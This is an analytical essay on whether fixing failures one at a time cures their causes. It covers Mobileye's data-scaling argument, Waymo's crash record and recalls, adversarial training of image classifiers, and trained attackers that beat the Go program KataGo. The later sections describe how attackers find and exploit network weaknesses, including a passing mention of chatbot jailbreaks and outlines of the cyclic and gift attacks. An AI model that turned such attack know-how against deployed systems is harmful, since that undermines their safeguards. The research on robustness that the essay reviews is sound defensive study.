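Nearly all the other steps come from common examples. Each pushes the weights in a random direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, and only about $1/\sqrt d$ of such a push falls along the direction that matters. Pushes of random sign add up like the steps of a drunken walk, whose distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. The accumulated noise is therefore about $\sqrt{T/d}$, and the ratio of signal to noise is

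$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}}=p\sqrt{T\,d}$$

The network learns the situation reliably only once this ratio reaches some constant. Taking the constant as one gives

$$T\gtrsim\frac{1}{d\,p^2}$$

If $d$ is 10,000 and the situation occurs once in a million examples, the network needs about 100 million examples, which include the situation 100 times. If the situation were ten times rarer, the network would need 10 billion examples, which would include it 1,000 times. So a rarer situation takes more examples to turn up and also has to turn up more times.

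The effect on the overall error depends on how much of driving consists of rare situations. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common situation has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ greater than 1. A smaller $\beta$ means a heavier tail. Suppose the network has learned the $i$ most common situations and fails on all the others. Its error $\varepsilon$ is then the total probability of the others, which is proportional to $i^{1-\beta}$. Written in terms of $\varepsilon$, the next situation to learn has a probability proportional to $\varepsilon^{\beta/(\beta-1)}$. Putting this in place of $p$ gives

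$$T\gtrsim\frac{1}{d\,\varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta-1)}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\varepsilon\propto T^{-(\beta-1)/(2\beta)}$$

For $\beta=2$ the error falls as $T^{-1/4}$, and for $\beta=1.25$ only as $T^{-0.1}$.

The heavy tail causes half of this slowness, and noise causes the rest. If a single encounter were enough, as the simple data engine formula assumes, $T$ would only have to reach $1/p$ and the exponent would double. With $\beta=1.25$, the exponent would be 0.2, which is still slow.

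The derivation applies to a small artificial problem, in which a network with one hidden layer is trained by plain gradient descent and 90% of the examples have labels chosen by a coin toss. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deep networks would do even worse. The argument also depends on ambiguous labels, such as "pass on the left" when that is one of several right answers. A pedestrian's position in a picture has only one right answer. The argument is therefore most relevant to a single network trained to steer from camera images by copying drivers, and less relevant to the labelled clips that Tesla used to teach its network to track a truck through flying snow.

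### Does it take $10^{20}$ times more data?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua turn to language models for evidence that learning is this slow. The Chinchilla law, named after a 2022 model, describes how a language model's loss falls with more parameters and training text. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua report that the error falls as $T^{-\alpha}$, where $T$ is the amount of data and $\alpha$ is below 0.1. Using 0.1, they calculate that reducing the error from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$ would take $10^{20}$ times more data. In a companion essay, they calculate that reducing it from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-6}$ would take $10^{40}$ times more.

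The Chinchilla law has a much larger exponent. Its source is Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, whose formula is

$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. Later work raised the exponent for data further. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed many of the original data points from a published plot and obtained 0.37. They also discovered that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, which one of its lead authors confirmed. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) arrived at 0.35 using results from a different collection of text.

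To divide the error by 100, one needs $100^{1/\alpha}$ times more data, so a modest change in the exponent has an enormous effect.

| Exponent $\alpha$ | Extra data for a 100 times smaller error | Extra data for a 10,000 times smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (Mobileye's assumption) | $10^{20}$ times | $10^{40}$ times |
| 0.28 (original Chinchilla fit) | about 10 million times | about $10^{14}$ times |
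| 0.35 (fit to other text) | about 500,000 times | about $2\times10^{11}$ times |
| 0.37 (corrected fit) | about 300,000 times | about $9\times10^{10}$ times |

Even these figures describe only the part of the loss that more data can remove. The constant 1.69 remains however much data a model is trained on, because no one can predict the next word of a text with certainty, so no amount of data can reduce the total loss by a factor of 100. Ignoring the constant does give an exponent below 0.1. In the original fit, going from 100 billion tokens to a trillion lowers the total loss of an extremely large model from about 2.00 to 1.85, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.03. But that curve is flattening towards 1.69, so the exponent can't be extrapolated to errors of $10^{-4}$.

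The theory fits the original Chinchilla exponent better than the one its inventors quote. They describe $\beta=2$ as a moderate tail like that of natural language and predict an exponent of 0.25 for it, close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues found. An exponent of 0.1 requires $\beta=1.25$, and the theory's inventors give no measurement from driving that supports this value.

We also don't know whether failures on the road fall at the same rate as a language model's loss. If they did, each additional nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold cut in failures, would take about 3,000 times more data with the original exponent, or about 500 times more with the corrected one. Simply collecting more driving data would still be a very slow way to improve, so the general warning holds even though the figure of $10^{20}$ does not.

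Mobileye has a commercial interest in that warning because it is developing its own self-driving systems. It published both essays on 27 May 2026, the day it announced Meteor. The essay with the derivation ends by directing readers to Meteor as a way around the problem.

### Making rare situations common in training

In the signal-to-noise formula, $p$ is a situation's share of the training data, which can differ from its share on the road. Engineers can raise $p$ by keeping rare clips and discarding routine ones. Making a situation ten times more common in the training set cuts the required number of training steps by a factor of 100. In the earlier example, the network would need a million examples instead of 100 million, and only ten of them would have to show the rare situation. The fleet would still have to drive past about ten million scenes to find those ten, but the network would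 train on only a million of them.

Tesla's data engine does this when its triggers select clips from the fleet. The Mobileye derivation is thus an argument against collecting driving data indiscriminately and for a well-targeted data engine. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list mining rare events among the methods that improve the ratio. They also list photorealistic simulation, which lets engineers choose how often a scene appears, and extra training tasks such as tracking objects, which have less ambiguous answers than "drive like this person".

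Their own proposal begins with a complaint about the objective. Imagine that a car fails every time it meets a motorcyclist lying in the road. Training normally minimises the average loss, and such scenes are so rare that they hardly affect it, so gradient descent has little reason to correct the fault. An older method called boosting gives more weight to whichever examples the model gets wrong, but it then also concentrates on examples with wrong labels, and it can't supply variations missing from the training set. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua instead want to minimise the loss on the worst scenario, averaged over many variations of it:

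$$\min_\theta\;\max_{s}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Here $s$ is a scenario described in words, $G(s)$ is a source of varied examples of it, and $\ell$ is the loss of the network $f$ with weights $\theta$. One mislabelled clip has little influence because its scenario also contains many correctly labelled clips. This objective resembles the worst-group loss that Sagawa and Hashimoto tested on images of birds against different backgrounds, except that nobody has to name the groups beforehand.

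Meteor, Mobileye's AI agent, is supposed to find the kinds of scenes in which a network fails. It searches millions of hours of recorded driving. A vision-language model has already described each clip in about 120 words and scored it for things like visibility and rarity. In one example, the agent examined a pedestrian the network had missed and guessed that the network relies on seeing a head, torso and legs together. It then searched for scenes with queries such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". If the network does significantly worse on the retrieved clips than on average, the agent accepts its hypothesis and adds the clips to the training data. If not, it treats the original failure as a fluke. If there are too few real clips, a generative model produces more, including versions at night, in rain or in snow.

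This is a reasonable way to look for the groups that Chang and colleagues assume, and the check on fresh clips is stronger evidence of a shared cause than a description written after two accidents. But Meteor can find only failures that the agent can put into words. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua build this limit into their definition of a reproducible error, which is one the agent can name. They report no failure rates from before and after a repair, and neither does Mobileye's announcement. The calculation of rounds depends on how many unseen related failures a repair removes, and that number is therefore still unknown.

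Meteor still repairs networks with training examples, so fixing a whole group of failures does not require a new architecture or edits to the network's internals. Chang and colleagues leave open whether a group needs more data or a better model. To find out, they suggest placing the training data on the same map as the failures. A region with many failures and few training examples probably needs more data, but if the network fails despite plentiful examples, the problem is more likely how it learns.

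They also accept that fixing failures one by one can be enough when the possible errors are few and easy to list, when the failures share no meaningful causes, or when fixing them as a group is orders of magnitude harder. It may also be the best available method when the goal keeps changing, as with a meme generator that has to keep up with people's tastes. After a dangerous failure, a company may need a narrow fix immediately, whatever it later learns about the cause.

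## What happened when self-driving cars were fixed after failures?

We can't tell from the arithmetic of rare scenarios how many unseen failures one repair removes, but Waymo's cars offer some evidence. They have driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, Waymo has repaired their software repeatedly, and federal rules require the company to report crashes. Both sides of the dispute can cite this record, because the cars crash far less often than human drivers but have repeated some mistakes after Waymo released a fix.

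### Crashes per mile

Waymo says its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with the number it would expect from average human drivers driving the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
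| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Anyone injured | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are approximate because they are based on the assumptions that the human figures are exact and that Waymo's crashes are independent random events.

The human figures come from police reports, which don't include every crash. Waymo therefore raises the human figure in the "anyone injured" row, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. A more serious limitation is that the comparison group includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars. The figures show that Waymo's cars do better than current traffic as a whole, which is a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver.

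Waymo takes its method from peer-reviewed papers by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, several of whom work for the company. The latest paper covers 56.7 million miles, and nearly four fifths of the miles used for the table were driven later. Waymo publishes the data other researchers need to repeat the calculation. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) mentions two outside analyses, by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, that support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

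Waymo's cars also had 92% fewer bodily injury insurance claims than the general driving population in a comparison over 25.3 million miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). They had 90% fewer than recent cars with modern driver assistance, so old cars explain little of the difference. The insurer Swiss Re did this research with Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it doesn't rely on company mileage. Its results are consistent with Kusano and colleagues' finding that Waymo's largest reduction is in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

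These comparisons set Waymo against human drivers, not against a Waymo that never learned from its failures, so they don't test the data engine itself. The change in Waymo's crash rate over time is more informative. An older worked example on Waymo's page gives 34 crashes with an airbag deployment over 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million miles. The next 200 million miles added about 46 such crashes, or 0.23 per million, while the human benchmark hardly changed. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also found that crashes per mile fell, even though the number of Waymo crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

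A halved crash rate is roughly what a working data engine should produce, but the effect of retraining can't be isolated from these figures. Waymo's cars combine trained networks with maps, written rules and remote human helpers, and the company also changed where they drive.

Tesla, which made the data engine famous, is newer to driverless service than Waymo. Both companies claim their cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times reports that federal regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, Texas. A day of driving is too little to show whether the Cybercab crashes more or less often than human drivers.

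### Passing stopped school buses

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, close to students getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October and said similar incidents had probably happened before (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called the incident an "edge case" (quoted by Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

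More cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses soon emerged. Atlanta's schools reported six between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin's school district had documented 19 by late November, according to an email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In one of the Austin cases, a student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while children travelled to and from school, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused.

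Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA that December. Its software is designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' movements. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. This was a regression, because the rule about priority vehicles was older and had not caused this behaviour until Waymo updated another part of the system.

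The fix changed the software's priorities so that clearing the way no longer outranked staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule, and every affected car had it by the time the company filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Waymo didn't explain in its filing whether engineers wrote a new rule, retrained a network or did both. The case therefore tests whether a deployed system can be repaired after a failure, but it may not test retraining on failure data.

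Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said that the update had brought performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area" (KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025)). Austin's schools counted at least five more violations after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, although some of those cars may still have been waiting for the new software during the two-week rollout. The rollout doesn't explain the violation on 19 December, when a camera recorded a car that slowed without fully stopping while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. By then the district's count had reached 22, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*.

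The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes another case in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote helper in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles, apparently driven by people, also passed the bus.

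In this case, the car's software couldn't determine whether the bus's signals were active, and the person it relied on made a mistake. Waymo's recall had described a different failure, in which the car was clearing the way for the bus. The two look alike on a bus camera, but correcting the car's priorities could not have prevented the second one. There were signs of more than one cause even before January. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the recalled fault, while Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December, and the August release can't account for any Atlanta incident before it.

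"Passing a stopped school bus" may cover several failure classes, each of which needs its own repair. The repeated violations therefore don't prove that the November repair was too narrow for the class it addressed. This matters for the dispute about patches because, by Chang and colleagues' calculation, the savings are large only when failures share a cause. Some of these failures apparently didn't, even though the most natural description grouped them together.

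### What the recall query can show

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem. NHTSA's main reason for opening it was that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date (Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). NHTSA will also investigate what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)).

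NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a news site's reading of the regulator's filing. Without the total, NHTSA's statement that "a majority" came after the fix is hard to interpret. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If there were ten incidents in those nine weeks and eleven in the next fifty, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by 80%.

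The cars were also driving more. They covered about two million miles a week in October 2025. Judging by Waymo's published totals, they averaged about 3.5 million a week in the first half of 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area alone. Weekly incidents would therefore have increased even if the failure rate per mile had stayed the same.

The rate of violations in Austin seems to have fallen. The school district recorded about 1.5 a week up to 20 November 2025, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). Its total then rose from 19 in late November to 23 in late January (Education Week, 2026), or roughly one every two weeks, though that period included the Christmas holidays. These are small numbers from one city, but they are consistent with a repair that removed perhaps two thirds of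 the problem.

Calculating a failure rate would require the number of stopped school buses that the cars encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), and also asked it to explain the role of its remote helpers.

Waymo's months without citations could mean that later repairs worked. Around the turn of the year, Waymo and the Austin district were collecting recordings of bus light patterns, which might help a car recognise active signals without human help. Collecting such recordings looks much more like a data engine than a change of priorities does. But a citation requires a camera on the bus and a district that follows up, and school buses hardly run in summer. Waymo's statement and NHTSA's can both be true if most of the later incidents happened between November 2025 and March 2026.

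### Driving into construction zones

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in late 2025. Baron reports that Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at the company, said at the time that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Within a year, both had caused problems for the cars.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction zone. Waymo stopped freeway driving again and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles.

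Waymo said the failures happened because its software sometimes did not recognise the construction zone and sometimes ranked avoiding other hazards above staying out of it. The fix addressed both problems and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and enabled remote helpers to assist more. These changes were much broader than its first response in April. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

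On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic (Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. In the department's view, the new incidents happened despite the corrective actions Waymo had taken after May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo said the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated performance.

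This is stronger evidence of a persistent failure than the school-bus query, because a regulator has reached a judgement and acted on it. The repair may still have helped. Officials have named incidents involving 13 cars between 11 April and 18 May, a little over five weeks, and three cars in the 19 weeks after freeway driving resumed. But this comparison also depends on how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period, and the department wanted them to stay out of construction zones altogether.

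Nothing in Waymo's filings indicates that the same piece of software caused both the school-bus and construction-zone faults. One could describe them as a single failure, in which the software ranks a lesser goal above an obvious duty to stop or keep out, but that description is as easy to invent afterwards as the one that linked a fire truck to a school bus. If the faults do share a cause, the November 2025 repair to the school-bus priorities was only a patch, and a root-cause fix would have prevented some of the construction incidents as well.

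Failures that persist after a repair are also overrepresented in public records, because regulators and newspapers have little to write about when a repair works. In an earlier recall, NHTSA (2025) recorded that Waymo's cars could hit gates and chains, and that the company had updated all 1,212 cars by the end of 2024. That repair received far less attention than the school bus failures. Baron also mentions a federal investigation that began in 2024 with 22 reports of collisions and other unexpected behaviour and ended after Waymo updated its software. A closed investigation doesn't prove that a failure is gone, but a fair count of repairs would have to include cases like these.

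Some of Waymo's responses didn't repair the driving software. In May 2026, for example, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. A pause can lower the crash rate by keeping cars away from floods, even if the network still cannot recognise deep water.

### How a safe fleet can keep making one mistake

A low crash rate and a stubborn failure are compatible because the rate averages over everything the cars do. For each situation $i$, let $p_i$ be how often a car meets it per mile, $f_i$ the chance that the car handles it wrongly, and $h_i$ the chance that the mistake injures someone. The rate of injury crashes is then

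$$\sum_i p_i\,f_i\,h_i$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, illegally passes one in ten, and injures someone in one of every thousand passes. In a million miles it would meet 100 buses, pass ten of them, and cause 0.01 injury crashes. Waymo's published total is 0.67 per million miles, so this failure would account for 1.5% of it. Illegally passing one in ten stopped school buses is a terrible record, but fixing it completely would barely change the total.

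Crash statistics don't count a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate implies about 11 injury crashes over all its driverless miles there up to June 2026. The school district recorded 23 illegal passes in about half a school year, and Waymo reported no collisions from the fault it recalled. The comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeway construction zones, because Waymo's human benchmark covers only surface streets.

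Defenders of the data engine can therefore point out that the sum has shrunk, and its critics that one $f_i$ is still too high. The sum is the better guide for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi, but a school district cares more about the single term because its children meet that situation every day.

The average is also weaker evidence about the safety of new software than about past driving. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but thousands of cars running the same software can acquire the same fault at once. Five of the Phoenix incidents happened on one day, and so did all seven of the Bay Area incidents in May. The intervals in the crash table are calculated as if events were independent, so they don't allow for a shared fault introduced by an update. The August 2025 release spread one such fault through the fleet within weeks, and the cars' earlier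 safe driving could not have revealed it.

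## Does training on attacks make a network robust to attackers?

Road situations that expose a fault in Waymo's software, such as a parked school bus, come up by chance, so a failure that is rare enough does little harm. But attackers look for failures and repeat whatever works. Spammers test messages against mail filters, and people who want forbidden instructions from a chatbot try jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

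Suppose situation $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of ordinary use, and the network handles it wrongly with probability $f_i$. In ordinary use the failure rate is

$$\sum_i p_i\,f_i$$

but against an attacker who can find the worst situation and bring it about, it is

$$\max_i\,f_i$$

The second expression doesn't include the shares $p_i$, so the rarity of a failure doesn't protect the network from an attacker. If a network always fails in 1,000 equally rare situations, fixing 999 of them removes 99.9% of the failures in ordinary use, but an attacker who finds the last one can still make the network fail every time.

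Training on attacks does make the remaining failures harder to find. When one input in a million causes a failure, an attacker who guesses at random needs about a million tries, which takes about 17 minutes at 1,000 tries per second. An attacker who can tell which guesses came close needs far fewer tries. A defence that leaves a weakness in place can still be worth having if it makes the weakness hard enough to exploit.

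### Attacking a network while it trains

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers to the attacks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write its objective for image classifiers as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

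Here $x$ is an image with the correct label $y$, drawn from the training data $\mathcal{D}$, and $L$ is the loss of the network $f$ with weights $\theta$. The attacker may add any change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. In the experiments, $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change that shifts each colour value by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. The inner part of the formula finds the allowed change that raises the loss most for each image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to make that loss as small as possible on average.

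No one can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it with gradient descent in reverse. They calculate whether slightly increasing each colour value would raise or lower the loss, move each value two steps in the direction that raises the loss, and limit its total change to eight steps. They repeat this ten times, then train the network on the altered image with its original label. Each training step takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

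Adversarial training is a data engine that uses a search algorithm instead of a fleet. Within every training step, rather than after a deployment, it finds the current network's failures, labels them and trains on them. Nobody has to label the altered images by hand, because a change of 3% is supposed to leave a picture of a horse looking like a horse.

Adversarial training is also a fix to the objective, because it minimises the average of the worst losses around each image rather than the average loss on the images themselves. Adding a fixed batch of altered photographs would not have the same effect, because the most damaging change depends on the network's current weights. Mobileye's proposal to train on the worst driving scenario has the same min-max form, but adversarial training looks for a separate worst case around every example.

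The formula also shows two ways the defence can fail. An attacker may find a damaging change within $\mathcal{S}$ that the search during training missed, or use a change outside $\mathcal{S}$, such as rotating the picture.

### Results for image classifiers

Researchers have tested adversarial training most thoroughly on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats, horses and ships. An ordinary network has almost no resistance to attacks on these pictures. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) tested one that classified 82.17% of unaltered images correctly but only 0.31% of attacked ones.

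Before Bartoldson and colleagues' work, the best defended network got about 71% of attacked images right, while the best ordinary networks got close to 100% of unaltered images right. To find out whether more computing power would close this gap, the team trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic images of varying number and quality. They then fitted a formula of the same form as the Chinchilla law, with training images in place of tokens and an adjustment for how realistic the synthetic images are.

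The formula showed that earlier networks were too large for the amount of data. With size and data better balanced, a network less than a third the size of an earlier record holder beat it by about one percentage point for the same computing power. A larger network, helped by 300 million synthetic training images, set a new record of 73.71% accuracy on attacked images and 93.68% on unaltered ones.

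But this formula also includes a loss that no amount of data or computing power removes, which limits accuracy on attacked images to around 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would also score about 90%, and that a network would need roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations of training to match them. That is hundreds of millions of times more than their record network used, and would take 25,000 modern AI chips about 3,000 years.

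The human estimate comes from the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that the record network misclassified under attack. Three members of the research team classified these images and got about 64% right on average. If they had got all the other images right, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues counted 727 images that the attacks had changed so much that the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of those, most of the three people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

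Part of the gap therefore comes from a fault in the test, which still counts "horse" as the correct answer for a picture that no longer looks like a horse. The training objective has the same fault, since it keeps the original label however the picture changes, and preliminary results suggest that attacks during training also produce such images. When these images are excluded from the test, the record network scores 79.49% and people about 96%, so most of the gap remains. The human figure is only a rough guide because it comes from three people who knew the research. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, and attacks designed to fool people might have fooled them more often.

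### The record in 2026

Bartoldson and colleagues' network has held first place since 2024 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended networks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it as number one. RobustBench tests networks mainly with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

The second-place network is the first-place network with an added operation that dampens small variations in its internal features. It has the higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but when testers used an attack adapted to the added operation, its accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of defended networks, still gives 75.28% as the highest score.

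Habibi and colleagues claim an even higher figure, 76.63%, for a network trained without attacks. Its units behave like coupled oscillators that pull one another into step, and it first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. Because the oscillators start in random positions, they had to use a different version of AutoAttack, so the score isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard. The score also seems too high, because in their own tests, images designed to fool a different network reduced accuracy to 70.59%. An attack aimed at the network itself should do at least as much damage, so AutoAttack must have missed many failures. The network's true accuracy under attack can't be much above 70.6%, and it may be lower.

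*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) showed that standard tests greatly overestimated how well this image defence resists attacks, using only existing techniques adapted to the defence. A good score on a fixed set of attacks mainly shows that a defence resists those particular attacks.

Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 96 defended CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and found that the defended ones were, on average, 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. The full set of 98 defended networks in the survey still classified only 53.44% of attacked images correctly on average. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average loss on unaltered images was 17.5 points, or 14.0 when Bunzel counted only exact matches of architecture. These losses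 are regressions under the fourth test of a root-cause fix, and a photo app that nobody attacks would get no benefit in return for them.

### Three attempts to repair a Go program

These disappointing results could be due to the difficulty of vision, where labels are sometimes unclear and robustness competes with ordinary accuracy. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, chose the board game Go because it has neither problem. The rules determine who has won, and a program can play well against attackers without playing worse against anyone else. They also chose it because Go programs are far better than any human player.

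In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search algorithm then explores how the game might continue. Search is measured in "visits" per move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64.

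In earlier work, several of the same researchers trained an attacker that beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, then surrounds and captures the ring. Apart from this "cyclic attack", the attacker plays so badly that it loses to amateurs.

The cyclic attack belongs to an unusually clear class of failures. People can describe the attack in a sentence, recognise new versions of it and easily teach a beginner to defend against it. If training on examples can remove a whole class of failures, it should remove this one.

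Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. After each one they trained new attackers, which could submit positions to the defended network but not inspect its weights.

KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from hand-built positions that showed the cyclic attack. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the defended program, with 8% of the computing power used for the defence. The attacker then won 92% of games, using a slight variation of its old strategy.

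Another attacker exploited a different weakness by tricking KataGo into giving away two stones in a situation where the rule against repeating a position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits after training with 6% as much computing power as the defended program, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from both new attackers to the training games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version even at 65,536 visits.

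The second defence automated this contest. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest attacker in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo soon beat each attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it remained resistant to earlier ones. It was still vulnerable to attackers it had not trained against. One attacker, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the computing power needed to train the final KataGo. The attacker from the ninth round used 26% and won 90% of games, or 42% when KataGo had 65,536 visits.

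The third defence changed the network's architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the board. Its developer had suggested that the network learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board. It reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. Without further training, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

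| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by an attacker from outside the rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by the attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
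| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two defences therefore fail two of the tests of a root-cause fix, because they don't protect against new examples of the same failure class and don't survive an adaptive attack. The cyclic attacks differ in the ring's size and position and in the stones inside it. Those differences hardly matter to a human defender, but training KataGo on some versions did not reliably protect it against others.

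### What the repairs bought

The defences did make KataGo harder to attack at high levels of search. The original attacker had quickly learned to beat the undefended program at those levels. After the nine rounds, the attacker that was not part of them won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and it had stopped improving after about 1,400 days of computing on a single graphics chip. The repair helped much less at low levels of search. The same attacker needed only 500 days on one chip to win over 60% of games at 256 visits, less than the original attacker had needed against the undefended program.

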